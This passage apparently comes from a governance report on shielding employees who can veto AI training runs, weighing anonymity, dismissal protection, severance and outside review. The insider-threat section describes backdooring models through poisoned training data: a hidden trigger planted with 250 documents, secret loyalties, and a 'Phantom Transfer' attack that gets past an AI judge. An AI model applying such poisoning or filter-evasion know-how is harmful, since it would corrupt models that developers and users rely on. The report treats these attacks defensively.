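| 20 | 5% | 200 hours | 64% |

Two hundred hours is a small expense next to the cost of a major training run, so the mistaken vetoes are the bigger problem. The company could avoid both problems by keeping the panel's membership secret. If an outside body draws three reviewers from a pool of forty and tells nobody else who they are, leaders can suspect each member with a probability of only 2.5%. This is difficult in practice, because a manager will notice that an engineer has spent ten hours on something else. All forty would probably have to set aside the same hours and have access to the same evidence.

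Secret membership also prevents leaders from comparing panels. If one approver vetoes two runs on separate random panels of three, there is a 90% chance that she is the only person who sat on both. Leaders who knew the panels' members could not be sure that the same person cast both vetoes, but she would be the obvious suspect.

### Random complaints at a garment maker

An employer can also protect people who speak up by adding false complaints to the true ones. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). They asked 2,245 workers at two factories by phone whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

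The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, the interviewer recorded the worker's answer. In the version the researchers call hard garbling, the system kept every "yes" and changed a preset 20% of "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this to the workers beforehand. A supervisor who somehow saw a worker's "yes" could not tell whether she had said it.

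| Type of harassment | Reported in the ordinary survey | Increase with hard garbling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

These figures exclude the false complaints. The researchers know how often the system adds one, so they can subtract the 20% from the recorded share and divide by the remaining 80%. For example, if 30% of the recorded answers are "yes", (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 12.5%, of the workers actually answered "yes".

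The researchers also tried two gentler methods. In some interviews, they chatted with workers first to build trust, and in others they did not ask for the names of the worker's team and supervisor. Neither method significantly increased reporting overall. Every worker had also received a promise of confidentiality, yet few reported physical or sexual harassment in the ordinary survey. Approvers might therefore not believe a laboratory that merely promised to keep their vetoes confidential.

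The explanation of hard garbling included an assurance that reporting was safe, so some workers may have responded to that assurance rather than to the method. Boudreau and colleagues checked this by asking everyone another sensitive question without garbling. Workers in the two groups answered "yes" about equally often, which suggests that the method itself mattered. About 9% of workers in the garbled survey gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how it worked. When the researchers counted all of these workers' answers as "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

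The same method would be a poor way to record vetoes. Researchers can correct a survey's statistics for false complaints, but a false veto stops a particular training run. If software turned 20% of approvals into vetoes, a panel of three would block 49% of the runs that all its members wanted to approve. A 1% rate would block only 3% of those runs, but it would do little to hide real vetoes. If an approver meant to veto 5% of runs, 84% of their recorded vetoes would be real, compared with 21% at the 20% rate.

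Boudreau and colleagues similarly argue that a noisy complaint can justify sending a manager to a training seminar or reviewing his work more thoroughly, but not dismissing him. A laboratory could likewise respond to a garbled warning by rechecking some data while the run continued.

Hard garbling would suit the kind of annual survey on interference that the FAA requires from Boeing. It could work even with forty approvers if the software changed exactly eight preselected answers, as the researchers tried to do within each group of ten. If ten approvers actually reported pressure, the estimated share would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points. If the software instead decided randomly and separately whether to change each answer, the typical error would be about twice as large.

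The results are also a reason not to hold back a complaint until a second person makes one, as some reporting systems do to protect the first. The researchers estimate that teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of a second report. Similarly, only one approver may notice a flaw in training data, and a laboratory that waited for two vetoes would then miss it.

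### Proving retaliation for a secret veto

An employee who claims retaliation generally has to show that her employer knew what she had done. If veto records are anonymous, a manager who correctly guesses who vetoed a run and punishes her has a strong defense, because he can say he did not know who it was. Under California's SB 53, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to her punishment, but even that is difficult if the person who punished her could not see her name in the official record.

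If an approver is dismissed after vetoing a training run, the custodian of the anonymized records can confirm, at her request, that she vetoed it on a certain date. This shows that she didn't invent the veto after losing her job, but it doesn't prove that her manager knew about it.

The company could close the gap with a contract that, after any veto, treats every panel member as the vetoer and requires the company to justify dismissing them, cutting their pay or rating them poorly. It would no longer matter whether the manager knew who cast the veto, because the company knows that someone vetoed the run and who was on the panel. The rule would also protect an approver whom leaders mistake for the vetoer and punish. The drawback is that a single veto on a panel of ten would give ten people extra protection, and the whole pool of forty would need it if the membership is secret.

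### Holding a secret vetoer to account

Anonymity also protects approvers who veto for bad reasons. An engineer might block a rival team's runs out of spite, or refuse all requests because she doesn't have time to read them. If nobody can find out who she is, nobody can question her, retrain her or take her off the panel. Honest requesters also can't ask what would satisfy her.

International courts face a version of this problem. *The Judicial Trilemma*, by Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, argues that a court's designers can give it high levels of only two of three qualities: independence, accountability and transparency. Accountability here includes governments' power to decide whether a judge gets another term, and transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. If governments can see a judge's votes and also decide on her reappointment, she has a reason to please them.

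Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union have renewable terms, but the court publishes a single judgment without dissents, so governments can't tell who voted against them. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights publish dissents, but they serve nine-year terms and can't be reappointed. Judges at the International Court of Justice publish individual opinions and have renewable terms, so they are the most exposed to retaliation by governments.

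Anonymity and protection from removal can partly replace each other for AI approvers. An approver with a single fixed term and protection after it ends could sign her vetoes openly, while one whose managers can remove her at any time needs anonymity more. A laboratory that gave approvers both would make them very independent but would have little control over bad ones.

The evidence on courts does not fit the trilemma neatly. Dunoff and Pollack (2022), in *The Road Not Taken*, compared dissents at the same three courts and concluded that every central claim in the debate over dissent was mistaken. That debate is partly about whether dissents threaten judges' independence, so a laboratory should not assume that signed vetoes will always make approvers timid. However, international judges are prominent and have other careers open to them, and an engineer may be easier to frighten.

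Sealed names are the best answer to the accountability objection, because they let someone other than the leaders an approver might need to refuse hold her accountable. The custodian can ask her to explain a veto, check whether she had read the evidence, and notice if she vetoes ten times as often as her colleagues. If she seems to be acting in bad faith, the custodian could take the case to a board committee without naming her, and reveal her name only if the committee agreed that the evidence met a standard set in advance.

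This still requires a trustworthy custodian, which could be one of the independent evaluators whom AI companies have begun to let into their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early examples. One staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to giving evaluators access similar to employees' access, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement.

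Charnock and colleagues make several recommendations for evaluators that would also suit a custodian of sealed names, though they do not propose giving evaluators that role. They want evaluators to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The quarterly report could include the number of vetoes and how many the company resolved. Visits of a few days or weeks would not be enough, because a custodian has to keep the names for years. Evaluators also need the company's permission to be there, so a chief executive might threaten to end the arrangement unless they revealed a name. The contract should let them keep the records after they leave and still bind them to secrecy.

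### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to have an internal process that lets covered employees (broadly, those responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents) report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that all employees, not only covered ones, can most likely use the process to report violations of the law.

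According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and share summaries with its officers and directors every quarter. To send monthly updates, the company needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a numbered mailbox. A laboratory could use the same mailbox to let requesters question an anonymous vetoer.

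The quarterly summaries help directors notice problems that managers have ignored, but they also go to the company's officers. If an engineer questions a change to the training data without accusing anybody, the executive who ordered the change may read a summary of her concern. If only three people examined that data, he can narrow the source to those three.

SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process, which the company runs. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that an employee needs only good faith to submit a report, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. Many approvers' doubts are honest but weakly supported, so an approver could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovered her name and punished her.

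The channel's greatest limitation for approvers is that a report does not stop a training run, which could finish before the first monthly update arrives. A developer could fix this by promising in its safety framework to pause any run challenged in an anonymous report until someone outside the requester's team has examined the evidence.

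## What it costs to make many staff hard to dismiss

Anonymity protects an approver only until someone guesses who she is, so a laboratory that wants independent approvers will probably also have to limit dismissals. But employers often have good reasons to dismiss people. Protected staff may put in less effort, poor performers may stay for years, and reorganizations may take longer. An approver who secretly works for a foreign government may also keep her access while the laboratory tries to prove it. Economists have measured how job protection affects effort, staffing and productivity, but no comparable measurement exists for malicious approvers, who could do the most damage.

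### Effort after the threat of dismissal ends

The clearest evidence on effort comes from a large Italian bank. In *Absenteeism and employment protection*, Ichino and Riphahn (2004) followed 858 people whom the bank hired between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will for their first three months. After that, if a court found a dismissal unjustified, the bank had to take the employee back and pay the lost wages. They missed 0.68% of their working time through illness during probation and 1.50% afterwards. The difference hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for season, personal characteristics and branch.

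Absence jumped when probation ended. Ichino and Riphahn argue that it would have risen gradually if new employees had taken more sick leave only because they were learning what their colleagues got away with. The jump was particularly clear among men, according to *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, their later article on the same bank.

In a year of 240 working days, the increase is from 1.6 days of absence per person to 3.6. If forty approvers reacted the same way, the laboratory would lose about 79 working days a year, or a third of one full-time employee's time. This loss is small, but absence is only a rough measure of effort, because an approver can come to work every day and sign requests without reading them.

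In Ichino and Riphahn's two other comparisons, better-protected employees were also absent more. German public employees aged 40 or over with at least 15 years of service, who could be dismissed only for severe misconduct, missed about 5.8% of their working time. Private-sector employees missed about 4.2%, after adjustment for age, health, education and type of job. In Italy, where firms with more than 15 employees faced much stricter dismissal rules, absence was 2.7% in larger firms and 1.6% in smaller ones. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the bank study because they compare different people, who may differ in ways the surveys did not record.

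The bank's experience also gives reason to be wary of probation. A laboratory might watch candidates for three months before admitting them to a protected pool, but it would learn only how they behave while it can still dismiss them.

Bank clerks in a country with high unemployment had more to fear from dismissal than AI engineers do. In Ichino and Riphahn's model, a worker takes time off until the benefit of a little more absence equals the expected loss from it:

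1 = (1 − p) × C′(a) × L

Here p is the strength of protection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), C′(a) is how much a little more absence raises the chance of dismissal, and L is what she would lose by being dismissed. L is small for an engineer who could find another good job within weeks, so the model predicts a lot of absence from her even without protection. If she works hard anyway, it is probably out of interest in the work, ambition or loyalty to colleagues, and protection removes none of these.

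L can still be large for an engineer with good outside offers, because she may lose a fortune in unvested shares. If L is small, she needs less protection, since dismissal would hardly hurt her. The laboratory would still need to protect her place on the panel, because an approver who leaves for a better-paid job loses her veto.

### Poor performers who stay

Protection can also reduce effort by keeping people who never worked hard. In 2004, Chicago's public schools and teachers' union agreed that principals could dismiss teachers with less than five years' experience for any reason, without the usual hearing. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, estimates that this reduced teachers' annual absences by roughly 10% and made frequent absences 25% less common. Most of the effect came from changes in who was teaching, though inexperienced teachers who stayed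 also improved their attendance modestly.

This suggests that the main drawback of protection is keeping people whom the employer would otherwise have replaced. A leading laboratory has far more applicants per post than a city school system, so it may have fewer such people. But a manager may not know for years that an approver has been signing documents without reading them, whereas a principal can count a teacher's absences.

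Dismissal procedures also take time. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that removing a permanent federal employee for poor performance could take six months to a year, and sometimes longer. Random assignment limits the damage a careless approver can do in that time. If a laboratory held ten major runs a year and drew three approvers for each from a pool of forty, she would sit on fewer than one panel a year on average. Her poor work would harm the company more in her ordinary job.

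The independent body that protects approvers could run the tests with planted flaws and remove any approver who repeatedly fails them. Managers would still judge approvers' other work and would need the body's consent only to dismiss them or cut their pay.

### Slower reorganization, and more invention

Between 1970 and 1999, courts in many US states created exceptions to the rule that employers can dismiss people at will. Because the states acted at different times, economists can compare firms in states that had changed the law with firms in states that had not. *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) used Census Bureau data on individual workplaces and found that fewer people changed jobs and fewer new firms started up after a state gave employees more protection. Workplaces also used more capital per worker, and their total factor productivity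 fell, meaning they produced less from the same combination of labor and equipment. But employment grew strongly at the same time, which is hard to explain if the exceptions simply made dismissals more costly, so Autor, Kerr and Kugler treat their findings as tentative.

The loss of flexibility may affect an AI laboratory more than most firms, because a laboratory can abandon a line of research within weeks. Suppose it closes a project with twelve engineers, three of whom are protected approvers. If it has no other suitable work for those three, it keeps paying them large salaries for doing very little. Exempting reorganizations from the rules would avoid this cost but reopen the restructuring loophole.

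The increase in capital per worker is also a warning, because firms can respond to costly dismissals by buying machines instead of hiring people. An AI laboratory already has AI agents that can review code and data. If human approvers become expensive, its leaders have another reason to give the work to those agents.

Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, found that the same kind of state laws had the benefit of increasing innovation. The strongest effect came from the "good-faith exception", under which a court can penalize an employer that dismissed someone in bad faith. Comparing firms' patents across states, they estimate that adopting this exception increased the number of patents by 12.2% a year and the number of times later patents cited them by 18.8%. The increase was statistically significant only in industries where innovation is important.

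Their explanation is that a company that can dismiss an inventor as soon as her invention succeeds can use the threat to keep more of the profit, so she has less reason to put in the effort. In *Labor Laws and Innovation* (2010), the same economists compare countries and emphasize that strict labor laws also commit an employer not to punish short-run failures, so its employees are freer to try risky ideas.

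The two sets of results are compatible, because protection could lower productivity in the average workplace while encouraging invention in the most research-intensive firms, which a laboratory more closely resembles. A mistaken veto also resembles a short-run failure, and an approver who fears dismissal for one will probably veto too few training runs. But patents measure inventions, and an approver's job is to check other people's inventions. The state laws were also much weaker than a rule requiring outside consent for every dismissal, so neither study can show how such a rule would affect a laboratory.

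### France's protected employees

For decades, employers in France have needed a labor inspector's permission to dismiss an employee representative. The inspector is a civil servant whom the employer neither chooses nor pays. The French Labor Code gives this protection to elected members of staff committees, union delegates, candidates in workplace elections and several smaller groups. Most elected representatives keep it for six months after leaving office, and union delegates who served at least a year keep it for twelve.

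The inspector hears both sides and checks that the dismissal is unrelated to the employee's role as a representative. If the employer alleges misconduct, the inspector decides whether it was serious enough to justify dismissal. If the employer is cutting jobs, the inspector checks that the economic reason is real and that the employer looked for another post for the employee. The inspector can refuse an otherwise justified dismissal in the public interest, for example because it would leave the staff without a representative. No answer within two months counts as a refusal. A dismissal without permission is void, and the employee can demand the job back.

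In France, the courts have ruled that an employer may not change a protected employee's working conditions without the employee's agreement, even if it could impose the same change on other staff. If the employee refuses, the employer has to drop the change or ask the inspector for permission to dismiss. This addresses one of the problems that troubled the Boeing engineers. A similar rule would prevent an employer from imposing a transfer on an AI approver just before a major run.

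The French system covers several hundred thousand people. Employers typically make between 10,000 and 25,000 requests a year to dismiss protected staff, and inspectors grant most of them, usually more than three quarters. The figures are rough and vary with the economy. If 500,000 people had protection and employers made 15,000 requests, they would be asking to dismiss 3% of the group each year. France has roughly 2,000 inspectors, so each would decide seven or eight cases a year, which is manageable alongside their many other duties.

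The high approval rate could mean that inspectors are lenient. It could also mean that the worst cases never reach an inspector, since an employer that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. Many requests also come from closures that affect everyone, or from departures the employee has agreed to, because those need permission too. In any case, mass protection does not seem to make people impossible to dismiss. Employers in France get rid of thousands of protected employees, but they have to give their reasons to an outsider first.

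A laboratory would struggle to copy the inspector's independence. It could appoint a retired judge for a fixed term and pay the fee in advance, but it would still have chosen the judge. Inspectors also deal with familiar questions, such as whether an employee stole from the till. It is harder to decide whether an engineer refused a training run out of caution or incompetence, and the inspector would need technical advice from someone outside the company.

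### How the US government withdrew protection

The US federal government can dismiss most of its career employees only for cause, and they can then appeal to an independent board. President Trump has long argued that this makes officials who influence policy unaccountable. In October 2020 he ordered agencies to move those officials into a new category, Schedule F, where they would lose these protections. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before agencies had moved many people, and his administration adopted a rule in 2024 to make a second attempt harder. Trump revived the plan on his first day back in office in January 2025, under the name Schedule Policy/Career.

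The Office of Personnel Management published the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect in March. The agency expects the rule to cover about 50,000 positions, or 2% of the federal workforce. The rule moves no one until the president issues a further order naming the positions. Unions have challenged the rule in court.

The rule's supporters argue that voters elect a president to carry out a program, and that officials whom the president cannot dismiss can delay or weaken that program without answering to voters. They also point out that removing a poor performer takes a long time. Its opponents expect officials to stop giving honest advice if they could be dismissed for it. Under the 2025 order, employees do not have to support the president personally or politically, but they must carry out the administration's policies faithfully or face dismissal. An official who objects to a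 policy on legal or scientific grounds may not know whether her objection counts as failing to carry it out faithfully.

A chief executive could make the same argument about approvers. The chief executive would say that the board appointed them to run the company, yet forty unelected engineers can stop its most important project. This argument has some force against approvers who use their vetoes to change the company's strategy, but much less against an approver who refuses to train a model on data of unknown origin. That approver is not choosing a different policy, and no board has approved training a secret loyalty into the model. The laboratory can weaken the argument by listing the grounds on which approvers may refuse.

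In the American example, the administration created a category outside the old protections and gave itself the power to decide who belongs in it, so it could remove people's protection without dismissing anyone or abolishing the rules. A chief executive could likewise reclassify approvers as "policy staff" or "leadership roles". The 2024 rule did slow the government down, since the new administration had to spend about a year publishing a proposal, inviting comments and answering them, but a company can often rewrite an internal policy in an afternoon.

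A laboratory could make its promise last by putting it in each approver's employment contract, which the laboratory cannot change without the approver's consent. Leaders could then offer worse terms only to new members of the pool. The laboratory could also require a board vote and a year's notice before any change takes effect, so a leader planning to misuse a training run would have to reveal at least part of that intention well in advance.

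### A malicious or compromised approver

Besides being lazy, unsuitable or surplus, an approver may be an attacker. A foreign intelligence service may have recruited her, or she may have a grievance or strong political convictions, or be acting under blackmail. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these motives and notes that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. It also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment in February 2026 that its security is not yet sufficient to defend against sophisticated insiders.

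A malicious approver can veto sound training runs to slow the company down, or sign a change that gives the model a secret loyalty. Her signature alone achieves little if two colleagues also have to sign. She is more dangerous if she also writes training code or prepares data, because she can then make the harmful change herself and disguise it from her colleagues. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior engineers have direct access to data and weights but attract less attention than executives. They consider post-training data a likely target. Most of it is private, so an attacker needs inside access, but someone with that access can study the company's filters and write examples that get past them.

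In research that Banerjee and Aarne describe, it took only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An engineer who prepares data could add that many in a morning.

A larger pool of approvers is more likely to contain an attacker. If each approver independently has a one in a thousand chance of being one, a pool of forty has a 4% chance of including at least one, and a pool of four hundred has a 33% chance. Those people would work at the company with or without protection, but protection lets them stay longer after someone becomes suspicious. It also makes approvers more attractive to recruit. A foreign intelligence service would value an engineer with a guaranteed four-year term more than one who might lose her job in the next round of layoffs.

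A for-cause standard makes this worse, because it requires the employer to show misconduct, and evidence of tampering may be nearly impossible to recognize. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge given an exact description of the attack still could not filter out the poisoned samples. A tribunal could examine the engineer's data and see nothing wrong with it. Or the company's only evidence might be a confidential warning from an intelligence agency, which it cannot show her.

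Lowering the standard of proof for dismissal would make it easier to remove spies, but it would also make it easier for a chief executive to remove an honest approver by calling her a spy. The laboratory can avoid some of this difficulty by making tampering easier to trace. If software records every change to the data and who made it, in a log nobody can alter, investigators can tell who changed the data without having to read it. Delaney and colleagues also recommend confidential channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them. An approver who was being blackmailed would be more likely to use one if she could step aside without losing her job or her protection.

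### Suspending access while employment continues

A company can stop an engineer from doing damage without dismissing her. It can revoke her access to the models within minutes and keep paying her while it investigates. The independent body can then take weeks to decide whether to dismiss her, because she can no longer reach the models. If she turns out to be innocent, she has kept her salary, her shares and her job.

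But an approver without access cannot examine a run or refuse it. If a chief executive expects one member of a three-person panel to refuse, they only have to keep that member away until the other two have signed, which might take an afternoon. It is easy to accuse careful approvers of spying because, like spies, they open unusual files and ask for data outside their own projects. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so the security team may not be able to resist the chief executive.

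US security clearances show how access rules can undermine job protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a worker at a submarine base who lost his job because the Navy had denied him a clearance. The Court held that the independent board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedure, but not whether the Navy had been right to deny the clearance. An agency can therefore remove someone with strong job protection by taking away a clearance she needs. In 2024 the US Justice Department's inspector general raised concerns that the FBI had suspended some employees without pay for long periods while it reviewed their clearances, and had given them too little opportunity to argue that the suspension was retaliation.

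Under French law, an employer that accuses a protected employee of gross misconduct can suspend the employee at once. If the employee is a union delegate, the employer must send its written reasons to the labor inspector within 48 hours, or the suspension is void. If the inspector refuses to allow the dismissal, the suspension is cancelled along with its effects, including any loss of pay.

A laboratory could adopt similar rules. The security team could suspend an approver immediately, but would have to send its reason to the independent body within two days. The suspension would end automatically after, say, five working days unless the body extended it. Any veto she had already cast would stand in the meantime. If she had not yet voted, the outside body that runs the draw would choose her replacement at random, so leaders could not pick a compliant one. If ten members of a pool of forty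 were compliant, however, the new draw could still select one of them. The body should therefore count suspensions and treat several during one run as a reason to stop the run.

The laboratory could often restrict an approver's access instead of suspending her. Her job requires her to read training data and record refusals, but not to change anything. Taking away her power to edit code, data and weights would prevent most tampering without affecting her veto. Managers could be free to do this on slight suspicion, but would need the body's confirmation to take away her right to read and vote. If she were suspected of theft, the laboratory would have to cut off all her access, because she could do harm just by reading.

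### Severance and outside review

Money is the simplest alternative to job protection. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and has $2 million in shares that she would forfeit if dismissed. If she needs six months to find an equally good job, dismissal costs her $2.25 million. The company could promise to give her the shares immediately, plus six months' salary, if it dismisses her without cause. She would then lose almost nothing if she were dismissed for vetoing a run. Startups often promise executives something similar in case a buyer dismisses them after a takeover, so the contract language already exists.

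This arrangement leaves managers free to reorganize and to dismiss poor performers, provided the company pays. It also avoids the problem of timing, since the two sides can argue about the money for a year without affecting a training run. But leaders can simply pay to remove an approver. If computing for a major run costs $2 million a day, the payment is little more than the cost of one day, and the company pays it, not the chief executive. The approver leaves well compensated, and a compliant colleague may take her place.

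The company could make a dismissal more expensive by having every pool member's shares vest if it dismisses any one of them without outside consent within a year of a veto. With forty members, that would cost $80 million and free the other thirty-nine to leave too, so leaders would be more reluctant to dismiss someone. But it would also give thirty-nine people a financial interest in a colleague's dismissal, and a company short of money might keep a spy in the pool rather than risk the payout.

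Outside review of each dismissal costs less than a for-cause standard because the reviewer only has to check that the engineer's refusals played no part in the decision. If a pool of four hundred engineers had twenty dismissals a year, and each review took three days at $5,000 a day, the reviews would cost $300,000 a year. The review has to happen before the dismissal takes effect, because a later review would be much like an ordinary lawsuit, even if the reviewer were more sympathetic than a judge.

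The drawback is that the reviewer depends on what managers write down. A manager who planned ahead could collect a year of genuine complaints about missed deadlines against an approver. The reviewer could check for this by comparing how the company treated other engineers with similar records, if the company had to hand over those records. Severance and review work well together because severance reduces an approver's fear of dismissal and review makes it harder for leaders to remove her from the panel.

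### Protection that begins with a veto

Leaders have the strongest motive to retaliate just after an approver refuses a training run, so a laboratory might protect her only for the following year and manage her like anyone else the rest of the time. This would do little for an approver whom leaders removed before she could object, but it would greatly reduce the number of people who are hard to dismiss.

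Giving staff a year of protection for refusing a run would also reward vetoes. Suppose an engineer hears that layoffs are coming and thinks she has a 30% chance of losing her job, which would cost her $300,000. The protection is then worth $90,000 to her. Even an honest engineer may have more doubts about a run when refusing it would protect her job.

In France, candidates in workplace elections are protected from dismissal, so an employee who expects to be dismissed can try to become a candidate just in time. The Labor Code therefore protects a late candidate only if the employer knew the candidacy was coming before calling the employee to the pre-dismissal interview. Courts can also annul a candidacy or union appointment whose only purpose was to protect the employee.

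A laboratory could use the same cutoff, so that a veto gave no protection against a layoff or disciplinary process that had already begun. It would have to record when each process began, or managers could claim after any veto that they had been planning the dismissal for months. Even then, engineers who heard rumors of a layoff before the recorded date might veto a run to protect themselves. The laboratory could also allow only one period of protection per term, so that an approver could not extend it with a new veto every eleven months. A third party could withdraw protection from vetoes cast in bad faith, but this should require strong evidence, because approvers who had to prove their sincerity after every veto would veto less often.

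The rule must also exclude routine requests, because an approver who refuses one every month or so would otherwise never lose her protection.

The incentive disappears if approvers are protected whenever they are drawn for a panel, however they vote. The table assumes ten major runs a year, panels of three drawn at random from forty approvers, and a 5% chance that any given member vetoes a run. Protection lasts for one year.

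| Who gets protection | People protected at any time | Reason to veto for one's own benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approver who vetoed | 1 or 2 | Strong |
| Everyone on a panel that vetoed | About 4 | Strong, and one veto also protects two colleagues |
| Everyone on any panel | About 22 | None |
| The whole pool | 40 | None |

Protecting everyone on any panel roughly halves the number of people who are hard to dismiss at any time, and it removes the temptation to veto for job security. An engineer cannot time her protection to coincide with layoffs, because she does not control when she is drawn for a panel. Leaders can still freely dismiss the other 18 approvers, including some they expect to object if their turn comes. Outside review of those dismissals would close most of that gap and add about one case a year.
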